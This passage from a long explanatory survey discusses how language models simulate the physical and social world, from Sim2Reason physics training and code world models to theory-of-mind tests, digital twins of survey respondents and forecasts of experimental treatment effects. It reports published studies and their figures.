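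The Carnegie Mellon team then used the simulator to produce practice problems, a method called Sim2Reason. A program joined parts into random scenes, ran them in MuJoCo and wrote questions such as "What is the velocity of block A at time 3 s?" During training, a language model earned a reward if its answer was within 5 percent of the simulator's. The researchers removed questions whose answer stayed the same when they took out part of the scene or glued parts together, because a model could get these right for the wrong reason. The smallest model's score on International Physics Olympiad problems rose from 5.7 to 13.2 percent with this filter, but only to 7.1 percent without it.

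The gains carried over to problems written by people. On 77 Olympiad mechanics problems, five open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters improved by 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points after training on at most about 6,400 simulated questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 19.8 to 25.2 percent, or about four more problems. It improved much more on questions from an Indian university entrance exam, from 34.4 to 52.3 percent. It also rose from 78.4 to 82.8 percent on a set of mathematics problems, so it may have become better at calculation in general as well as at physics.

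The models only read questions in text and received a reward for correct numbers. They never saw a scene or controlled the simulator, although team member Deepak Pathak says in Wevolver's *Virtual Worlds Teach AI To Think Like a Physicist* that they "learn by observing how the world evolves". In the sample solutions that Prabhudesai and colleagues published, the trained model writes down equations and solves them. The training seems to have made the models better at applying rules, but there is no sign that it taught them to simulate step by step.

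### World models written as code

A model can also write a program that simulates a whole environment, then use it to try many actions before choosing one. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and records of five matches of each. The model wrote Python code that listed the legal moves and calculated the next state. Automatic tests checked this code against the recorded matches, and the model revised it whenever a test failed. A standard search method then used the code to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

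In nine of the ten games, this player beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. Four of the ten were new games the researchers had invented, so the model could not have remembered code for them. The method had the most trouble with gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. Even after 500 calls to the model, the code predicted fewer than 80 percent of new game states correctly. The player still did well against Gemini, mainly because Gemini played gin rummy badly.

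The rules of a board game contain the entire transition rule, but a description of an everyday situation almost never does. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested a harder case, small video games whose rules players have to discover. An agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against everything it had seen, simplified it and used it to plan. It completed 15 of the 25 public games. This is good evidence that a language model can find a transition rule that nobody has told it, but the agent did so through direct experience of playing each game, and none of that experience was physical.

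Code is also easier for people to read, test and correct than a rule hidden in a neural network, as *Code World Model* (2026) points out. The researchers who studied planetary orbits had to train probes and fit formulas just to guess which rule their networks were using.

### A tool that turns objects around

Even a perfect simulator is of little use to a model that can't interpret its output. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) showed GPT-5.2 pictures of a stack of cubes and three other stacks, and asked which of the three was not a rotated copy of the first. People get about 79 percent of these puzzles right, and GPT-5.2 got 50 percent without help. With a tool that could rotate each stack by any angle and return a picture, it scored between 50 and 62.5 percent over ten runs.

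GPT-5.2 scored 85 to 97.5 percent when the tool could also return every stack to a standard position. Matching stacks then looked identical, so the model only had to compare pictures. In a separate test, the model saw pictures of an object before and after a 15-degree turn and had to say which way it had turned. It identified only one of six directions correctly. The tool rotated objects correctly, but the model couldn't use the pictures to decide what to do next.

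*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models that can draw pictures as they reason. Even correct pictures of the intermediate steps did not help them. But McCarty and Morales found that strong models can follow changes to a shape when they work in words, so a different kind of output might have helped GPT-5.2 more. The tool already held an exact model of each stack, so a program could have listed the cubes' positions and checked all 24 ways of turning the stack without drawing anything.

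### A simulator with missing physics

The simulators discussed so far have mostly had the right laws. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. An AI agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. The agent receives the results of one heating experiment, can design four more, and has a simulator to fit to the data. For each property, it must give a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value.

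In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator leaves out something that affects the plate, such as a glued joint or conductivity that changes with temperature, and the agent has no correct alternative. An agent that judges its own uncertainty well should still be right about 95 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 99 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94 percent, but Claude Opus 5.5 was right only 62 percent of the time, and three smaller open models between 20 and 38 percent. The leading models did well when the simulator had the right physics, even if its settings were too coarse.

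The two successful models often designed experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. Suppose a plate conducts heat better as it gets hotter, but the simulator uses a constant conductivity. If you heat the plate strongly, fitting the simulator to the data gives a value that is too high for room temperature. If you heat it gently, the conductivity barely changes and the simulator is nearly correct. In one such task, the true value was 0.70. Opus 5.5 used only strong heating and gave a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating and gave 0.68 to 0.72.

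Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges made no difference. Their estimates improved when they were told Astra's strategy, but their ranges also narrowed and still often missed the true value. More reasoning helped much more. At a higher setting, Opus 5.5 was right 97 percent of the time, though it wrote about 13 times as much.

The temperatures in a further experiment always fell within the ranges that Astra and the current Claude models predicted, even when the models' estimates of the properties were wrong. The orbit networks also predicted well without having learned the force of gravity. A simulator can therefore pass every test on familiar kinds of data and still be wrong about the object it describes. The benchmark may also be easier than real laboratory work, because its "real" plates were more detailed simulations, which contained only flaws that the researchers had thought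 of.

A program can run a rollout almost exactly, however many steps it takes, which removes one of the main weaknesses of simulating in a language model's own network. But it can only work out the consequences of the laws and numbers that someone puts into it, and these have to come from text or measurement. For the ball on the table, text can supply the law of gravity and a typical table height, but someone has to measure how fast this particular ball is rolling.

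## Predicting what one person believes and will do

A system trained on text should have better material for predicting people than for predicting objects. Text contains little about how hard a child grips a wet glass. But if the glass breaks and the child hides the pieces, her behavior depends on what she fears and who she thinks was watching, and people write about such things constantly in novels, letters and advice forums.

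Much of social life also takes place in language. An exchange of angry emails is a large part of the quarrel itself and shows what each person did next, whereas a written account of pouring water only describes the event. Such exchanges still leave out tone of voice, facial expressions and the replies people decided not to send. Novels describe private thoughts, but novelists invent these thoughts, and characters often have clearer motives than real people.

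### Two accounts of how people read minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework* (2014) summarises the two main accounts of how people do this. According to theory-theory, people apply everyday psychological rules, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. According to simulation theory, people pretend to be in the other person's situation and use their own decision-making to see what they would decide.

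Suppose a colleague has crossed town to meet you for lunch, and you want to know whether she will mind if you cancel. You could apply the rule that people dislike wasted effort and conclude that she will. Or you could imagine yourself in her place and notice how you would feel.

If theory-theory is right, a language model's lack of a human life is not a serious obstacle. Writers state the rules of everyday psychology all the time, and you can apply a rule about embarrassment without ever having been embarrassed. If simulation theory is right, the lack seems to matter more, because the model has no human experience to draw on. But training adjusts the model to predict what people wrote next in an enormous number of situations. When it continues a text in someone's voice, it therefore uses a mechanism shaped by other people's decisions, which may partly make up for the missing experience.

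The two methods should produce different mistakes. A system that relies on general rules will tend to portray people as too typical of their group. One that relies on its own decision-making will tend to portray them as too much like itself. Developers train most language models to be well-informed and polite, so these models will tend to portray people as more well-informed and polite than they are.

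### Where Sally will look

The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved. Someone who tracked only the marble's location would say the box.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that large language models could solve false-belief tasks. Ullman replied in 2023 that trivial changes to the tasks made the models fail. In one of his stories, a transparent bag of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". The model still predicted that someone looking at the bag would believe it contained chocolate. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General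 Mechanisms* that false-belief stories are common in training text, so a model might have learned the stories or their usual plot.

Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that adults sometimes fail altered versions too, so such a failure doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. Sclar and colleagues then used a search program to find difficult stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things. On these stories, GPT-4o was right only 9 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Because the program searched for stories the models would get wrong, these figures are weak evidence of how often they fail on ordinary ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that further training on stories of this kind raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

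*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on the standard task rose with model size in one family, Olmo2. The task is now easy even for fairly small open models such as Qwen2.5-14B, so researchers have moved on to testing whether models can use a belief to predict or choose an action.

### From beliefs to actions

The same words can mean different things depending on what someone believes. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) use the question "Can you open the window?" Suppose the handle is broken. If you know this and the speaker doesn't, the question is a request, and you should explain that the window won't open. If you both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window opens despite the broken handle.

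Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulated conversations of this kind and asked GPT-4o-mini what the listener would do next. It often chose an action that did not fit what the characters believed. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. However, *DialToM* (2026) cites two more recent tests, SimpleToM and RecToM, in which leading models also identified people's mental states but failed to predict the behaviour that follows from them.

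*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having them control agents in a simulated house, where each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. For example, an agent might know which object had to be moved but be unable to enter the room containing it. It then had to work out which partner could help and what that partner still needed to be told. The researchers kept only tasks that the agents could complete when they all had full information, so that failures would mostly come from misjudging what others knew.

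On the harder of two task sets, no model completed any task in all three attempts, and the best model succeeded in 6.7 percent of single attempts. The same models averaged 45 percent on direct questions about what another agent knew. Juneja and colleagues traced 93 percent of the failures they examined to poor coordination, such as withholding useful information or messaging the wrong partner.

The easier set does not show a general gap between knowing and doing. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39.2 percent of attempts on that set but answered only 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 12.5 percent of attempts and answered 34.2 percent of the questions correctly. The low scores also partly reflect how the researchers made the tasks. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and 80 to 90 percent of those examples were tasks that models such as GPT-5.4 had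 failed. The results show that strong models can still fail at coordination, but they don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary household.

### Looking up who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined what happens inside a model when it answers a question about a belief. In one of their very simple stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer in a busy restaurant, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, so Bob doesn't know what is in the cup, while Carla believes it contains coffee.

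The model labels each item by its order among items of the same kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. When the model reads "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup with that word. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to look up the matching drink's label, "second drink", and then uses that label to look up the word "coffee".

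To check this account, Prakash and colleagues copied Llama-3-70B's internal activity from a second story, in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, into the original story. When they copied activity from the middle layers, the model answered the question about Carla's cup with "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The lookup account predicts this mistake, because the copied activity contained the label "first drink" and the first drink in the original story was beer. When they copied activity from later layers, after the second lookup, the answer changed to "tea".

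If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, a third lookup brings information about Carla into the model's answer about Bob. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in two other models, one with 405 billion parameters. However, they used two-character stories whose questions the models already answered correctly, so the results may not explain how models handle harder cases or why they fail.

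The mechanism is much like the one that finds an apple in a box. Sahin and colleagues tested how much of it is specific to reasoning about minds. They compared false beliefs with outdated photographs, which show a scene as it was before something moved. They also used two cases from the programming language Python. If a program makes b a copy of the list a, b keeps its old contents when a changes, but if b is only another name for a, b changes too.

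In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads detected all three kinds of outdated information. Individual heads' effects on beliefs correlated with their effects on photographs (0.76) and code (0.90). A separate group of heads in later layers then fetched the answer. The researchers measured how the first group's activity differed between outdated and current photographs, then added this difference to the model's activity while it read stories about beliefs. This shifted the model's answers slightly more than adding the difference taken from belief stories did. The transfer to code was weaker, with less than 40 percent of the effect of the difference taken from code itself.

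People seem to differ from the model, since a region on the right side of the brain usually responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though some researchers dispute how specialised it is. The model's method is closer to applying a rule (anything cut off from a change keeps the old version) than to imagining being Sally. That fits theory-theory better than simulation theory, at least for this task. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism it uses only for beliefs.

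### Writing out the mental state

A model can also simulate a social situation in writing, by listing what each person believes and wants and then working out what an action would change. In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tested such a procedure, MENTIS, on 448 decisions by invented characters. In one, Alice wants to keep Bob from finding a folder without letting him notice that she is doing so. The right choice among the six possible actions is to send him to look somewhere else. The other actions include tearing something up and handing it to Bob.

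MENTIS has the language model describe the current physical and mental state, and then what Alice herself can see and infer. For each possible action, the model predicts the next physical state and the next mental state (for example, whether Bob becomes suspicious). It then scores each outcome on whether it is physically possible, fits what Alice wants and is socially appropriate. A fixed rule picks the action with the best score. These steps make up one turn of the simulation loop, with beliefs and feelings included in the state.

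Fei and Zhao tried several methods with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The scores below are averages on a measure similar to the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| See only the six actions, without the story | 31.3 |
| Answer immediately | 63.3 |
| Reason in writing first | 74.6 |
| Reason six times and take a majority vote | 77.9 |
| Describe the state, without simulating | 82.6 |
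| Full MENTIS procedure | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Every model did best with the full procedure. When Fei and Zhao removed the mental state, the average score fell to 75.8, hardly better than ordinary written reasoning. Removing the physical state instead lowered it to 71.4. Predicting what someone will do evidently requires knowing where things are as well as what the person thinks. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement over an immediate answer was largest for scenes about relationships between people, where its score rose from 66.5 to 92.9.

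These results are good evidence that an explicit simulation helps, but some of the gain may come from extra computation. The majority vote was meant to rule this out, but MENTIS works through six possible futures for each decision, which may take more computation than six attempts at an answer.

To find out which stage caused the most errors, Fei and Zhao replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's output at each stage with the correct version. Correcting its predictions of the next state helped most, raising its score from 90.7 to 94.2. Correcting its description of the current state raised the score to 93.5. The difference between these two gains is only about three decisions out of 448, and Fei and Zhao ran this test on only one model.

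The test covers a single step, so it doesn't show whether errors would build up over a long conversation. It also has correct answers because the characters are invented and the story contains what the reader needs to know. Real people have habits and histories that no short description includes, and they don't always do what makes the most sense.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 adults in the United States in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, beginning with their life story, and the twin received the transcript before it answered questions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for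 money, then repeated both two weeks later.

The study became known for the result that the twins were 85 percent accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this does not mean that they gave the right answer 85 percent of the time. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers:

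relative accuracy = twin's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with themselves

Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The interview-based twins now match 69.4 percent of people's answers, and people match 79.5 percent of their own when asked again, for a relative accuracy of 87 percent. But always choosing the most common answer in the sample matches 59.3 percent, a relative accuracy of 75 percent. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age, gender and race, do little better, at 60.4 percent. The interview therefore closes about half of the gap between choosing the most common answer and people's own consistency. When the twins also received answers to other survey questions, they reached 72.8 percent.

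This improvement is real, but it doesn't require simulating anyone's thinking. Participants answered about one survey question in ten outright in their interviews and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A conventional statistical method with no model of a mind scored 72.6 percent, almost the same as the best twins, though it had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to the same questions, which the twins did not.

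### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave each digital twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, money and other subjects. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news story or apply for a job. The study was published in *Science Advances* (Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*).

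Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's. An exact match scores 1, and a miss by one point on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20.

The main twins ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

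### How both results can be true

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose that three people rate three statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 7, for strong agreement. Their twins know nothing about them as individuals and always give the average answer:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Every twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I try to tell the truth | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
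| I would pay for online news | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| I would share a story I knew was false | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The twins look excellent when judged one person at a time. Their answers are off by two-thirds of a point on average, an accuracy of 0.89 on the measure Peng and colleagues used. The correlation between each person's three answers and their twin's is at least 0.96, because everyone agrees with the first statement more than with the last.

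On each statement, the twins give Ana, Ben and Cleo the same answer, so they can't show who agrees with it most. Peng and colleagues count the correlation in such a case as zero. Their figure of 0.20 comes from comparing people on one statement at a time, while the study by Park and colleagues originally calculated its correlations across each person's questions. The 85 percent figure is a different measure, but it has the same weakness as correlations across questions, because a twin can get much of that score by giving the answers most people give.

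The correlation can also improve when accuracy doesn't. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with full information might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. In the actual study, full information raised the correlation from 0.15 with demographic facts alone to 0.20, while accuracy hardly changed.

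The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, because Park and colleagues later applied several of the tests from the other study to their own twins and got better results. The two studies' findings on the five distortions that Peng and colleagues identified are as follows:

| Distortion | Twins in the study by Peng and colleagues | Twins with interviews and surveys in the study by Park and colleagues |
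|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Closer to a generic model's answers than to the person's | Matched the person 73 percent of the time and a generic model 64 percent |
| Stereotyping | Closer to a twin with only demographic facts than to the person | Slightly closer to the person |
| Uneven accuracy between groups | More accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics | Gaps by education and income no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency |
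| Ideological bias | More trusting of other people and more favourable to technology | Almost no liberal or conservative lean |
| Too much rationality | Better informed and more rational than the people they imitated | Also too rational, and extra information did not help |

Some rows compare different things. For instance, a twin's answers could be politically balanced and still show too much trust in technology. The most likely reason for the better results is that the General Social Survey asks about subjects that also come up in a two-hour interview, such as work, religion and family, whereas many of the 19 studies asked about situations much further from the material the twins were given. The two studies also used different models and personal data, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

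The twins make both kinds of mistake we would expect from the old accounts of mind-reading. They stereotype, as a model would if it relied too much on general rules. They are also too rational, as a model would be if its own knowledge and habits affected its imitation of a person. In studies with factual questions, the twins tended to answer every question correctly, even when the people they were imitating did not.

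The twins also relied on recall. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment that psychologists have often written about, but not in a newly designed experiment on the same tendency. If they had simulated how a person chooses, the new design should have made much less difference.

Park and colleagues found a similar limit when they looked at behaviour instead of opinions. Their participants played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions by twins with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predictions by twins with only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was some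 room for better predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

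## Predicting how groups of people respond

Language models predict a group's average response much better than they predict individual responses. A charity choosing between two fundraising letters, for example, only needs to know which one brings in more on average. A model may therefore identify the better letter even if its digital twins, which simulate individual donors, don't capture how those donors differ.

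### One simulated answer at a time

To measure the treatment effect of a new letter, the charity could send it to a random half of its mailing list, send the old letter to the other half, and compare the average donations. Researchers can replace the people with a language model. They describe a participant to the model, show it the text that this participant would read, and collect the answer it gives on the participant's behalf. They repeat this for many participants in each condition of the experiment, then subtract:

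predicted effect = average simulated answer with the treatment − average simulated answer without it

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used language models to simulate an experiment in which 522 people had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these people, 244 had seen a label from an AI system, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". For every rating, the researchers gave a model the headline, the label if there was one, and a short description of the person, including political affiliation and sometimes age, gender or education. The model had to reply with a whole number.

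With political affiliation controlled for, the labels accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's ratings. They accounted for about 0.2 percent in GPT-5.2's ratings, but 16.8 percent in those of a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. The labels affected both models' ratings, as they did people's, but their effect on the Llama model's ratings was far too large.

These participants are simulated only in a loose sense. A model that replies with one number doesn't show intermediate states, such as a reader first believing the headline and then noticing the label. The model might track such states internally, but the method doesn't require or check for this.

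### Seventy survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published a much larger test of the method in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 experiments that other researchers had run on nationally representative samples in the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. According to a commentary on the study by the economist Steve Bickley, GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the experimental messages and the survey questions, and estimated how those people would answer.

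GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 in the 2024 working paper, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), and similarly high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, and combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

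The result for unpublished studies makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was just recalling the answers. It could still have applied general rules, for example that people like a policy more when their own party supports it.

Predictions can also correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate with them perfectly. GPT-4 similarly predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign could use such predictions to choose between messages, but not to decide whether the best one is worth its cost.

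Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that each compare many treatments, but they were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The drop may be partly due to the design of these studies, because treatments with the same goal often have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank.

### Why averages are easier than individuals

Models can predict the average effects of experiments, but descriptions of participants explain little of the variation between individuals, as *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) notes. These two findings are compatible. Suppose eight people say how likely they are to donate, from 0 to 10. Four have read the old letter and four the new one:

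| | Old letter, real | Old letter, simulated | New letter, real | New letter, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Second reader | 9 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Third reader | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Fourth reader | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The simulated answers are off by 3 points on average, and the most generous readers don't get the highest simulated answers. But the predicted effect of the new letter, 1 point, is exactly right, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out within each average.

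Subtracting one average from the other also removes any error that is the same for both letters. If the model makes every reader 2 points too generous, both averages rise by 2 and the effect is still 1 point. But subtraction doesn't remove an error that depends on the letter. If the model makes only readers of the new letter half a point too generous, the predicted effect becomes 1.5 points, and simulating more readers won't correct it.

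Lifelike answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has predicted a treatment effect accurately. A model could reproduce exactly how generosity varies with age and income and still be wrong about the letter's effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested this with 11 interventions and 59,508 people in 62 countries. The match between a model's answers and the statistical patterns in people's answers was only weakly related to how accurately the model predicted the effects. Changes that made the answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. One possible explanation given in the study is that people interpret a message through their own experience, which isn't in the text of the message.

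### Forecasting the result directly

Researchers can also ask a model directly what an experiment will find. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can large language models help predict results*, using a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

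In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt gave newer models a broader test. Economists often register an experiment before they know its results by publishing a description of what they will do and measure. Vivalt gave the models these descriptions and asked for numerical forecasts, such as how many percentage points a set of pricing conditions would add to the probability that a shop visitor buys something. The models couldn't search the web or run code.

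Vivalt expressed effects on purchases, test scores and other outcomes in standard deviations so that they could be compared. The standard deviation measures how widely individual outcomes spread around their average. If 20 percent of a shop's visitors buy something, the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations means 4 more buyers per hundred visitors.

GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be about 2 buyers per hundred visitors in this shop. A benchmark that always predicts the average effect in the other papers had a median error of 0.082, or about 3 buyers. The average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for the benchmark and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

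Some of Astra's measured error comes from noise in the published results, since every experiment has a limited number of participants. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.032 for the benchmark.

The predicted effects were also about the right size. When Astra predicted that one effect would be 0.10 standard deviations larger than another, it was about 0.086 larger on average. GPT-4 exaggerated much more in the survey experiments, though the studies and methods differ. The models also gave each forecast a range meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, the figure was 65.3 percent.

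To avoid testing the models on results in their training data, Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public after each model's training or knowledge cutoff, which for Astra was the end of April 2026. She also searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, CVs and news reports, and asked the models whether they remembered any results. They reported remembering none from the papers she used but some from papers she had already excluded, so the question seems to have worked. Even when she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast most accurately, the forecasts for the rest still beat the benchmark, which a few leaked results could not explain.

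The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Vivalt's procedure drew 14,103 questions from the registrations, but only 1,459 reached the main analysis, mostly because the papers contained no clearly matching result for the rest. Experiments with detailed plans and clearly reported outcomes may be easier to forecast than most, and the models tended to do better when the description was longer.

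### Does simulating the participants help?

In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 answered for described respondents, and the researchers estimated the effects by comparing the answers across conditions. In Vivalt's study, the models predicted the effects directly. The distinction isn't completely sharp, and *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) classes the *Nature* study as forecasting. No published test seems to have had one model predict the same human treatment effects in both ways, so the evidence on whether simulating participants improves predictions is indirect.

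The best evidence that running a simulation can reveal more than asking the model directly comes from *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2026), which had language models play people in situations such as an auction. The prices in the simulated auctions closely matched the predictions of auction theory. When asked directly to predict the prices, the model gave inaccurate answers, but they became much more accurate once it was given equations fitted to the simulation's results. Because the comparison was with auction theory, the study doesn't show that simulation predicts the behavior of real bidders better than asking the model does.

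Simulating survey participants separately seems to add little. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compared two ways to predict how a demographic group would answer. The model consistently predicted better when asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option than when each invented person chose one option and the votes were counted. Using more than about 30 invented people brought hardly any further improvement.

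Vivalt tried different instructions for her forecasts. In one version she asked the models to start from the results of similar studies, which relies on recall, and in another she asked them to consider several ways the experiment could turn out. Neither changed the accuracy much, but the models reasoned at length before answering in every version, so they may have used both methods regardless of the instructions.

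In an auction, unlike in a survey, each person's response depends on earlier bids. A general rule or a half-remembered study is less likely to cover a whole sequence of reactions than to cover a single answer, so simulation would be most likely to help with predicting interactions between people.

### Simulated advisers in discussion

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated interactions of this kind. They started from a 2022 study in which people made foreign-policy decisions alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where a leader decided after hearing from advisers. Each of its three tasks tested a known bias. In one, people chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading either how many people each option would save or how many would die. People take more risks when the text describes losses. Another task tested whether people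 were more likely to think a military incident was deliberate if it had killed someone, and the third tested whether they rejected a proposal because it came from an adversary.

Zhu and colleagues ran one GPT-4o agent for each of the 3,213 people in the original groups. Each agent had a role and a description based on the original survey. In every round, the agents read the discussion so far and either posted a message or passed. At the end, each agent privately recorded a decision. The group's decision was the median of these in groups of equals and the leader's decision in the other groups.

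The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of the six comparisons. In four, they also agreed on whether the effect was statistically clear. With only six comparisons, random guessing would get at least five directions right about 11 percent of the time. In one mismatch, human groups of equals were more inclined to see a deliberate attack when people had died, but the simulated groups showed no clear effect. In some transcripts, the agents focused on the words "without further information" in the task and agreed to wait for more evidence, paying less attention to the deaths.

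This procedure is closer to the simulation loop than a survey answer is, because the discussion so far is the state and each round updates it. The study still can't show that simulating the discussion was useful. Discussion had not significantly reduced the biases in the human experiments, so predicting that groups would behave like individuals would have been about as accurate. The biases are also among the most famous in psychology, and the human results had been public for about two years when OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have reproduced some of them from its training data.

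Zhu and colleagues also compared individual GPT-4o answers with and without descriptions of the participants. The answers led to the same conclusion as the human data in all three tasks when descriptions were included, but without them GPT-4o wrongly showed a clear effect in the task about the adversary's proposal. The descriptions had a larger effect on the spread of answers, which became noticeably closer to the human spread in two tasks.

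### When a prediction of zero would pass

Critics of simulated participants point out that many real treatment effects are very small. Researchers often validate a simulation by checking whether its effect falls within a fixed margin of the human one. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) shows that this test can be uninformative. If the real effect is 0.03 standard deviations and the margin is 0.10, a program that always predicts zero will pass. Researchers can address this by checking that the model predicts more accurately than such a program, as Vivalt did.

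Small effects also lead to false alarms. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a replication of 156 experiments from psychology and management. Language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the human study had found none. Suppose a researcher uses such a model to screen 100 ideas, of which 10 work. If the model produces an effect for 8 of those 10 and for 72 of the other 90, then only 8 of the 80 ideas it selects work, the same one-in-ten rate the researcher would expect from choosing at random.

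Those percentages are the highest for any model tested. A human study that finds no significant effect may also have missed a real one. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by ranking ideas by predicted effect and testing only the top few, because the ranking stays correct even if every predicted effect is twice as large as the real one. Hullman and colleagues reply that such rankings are less precise than they look. Manning and colleagues checked the predicted direction of 12 effects and found that 10 were right and that the two wrong predictions involved smaller effects.

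### People who are too much alike

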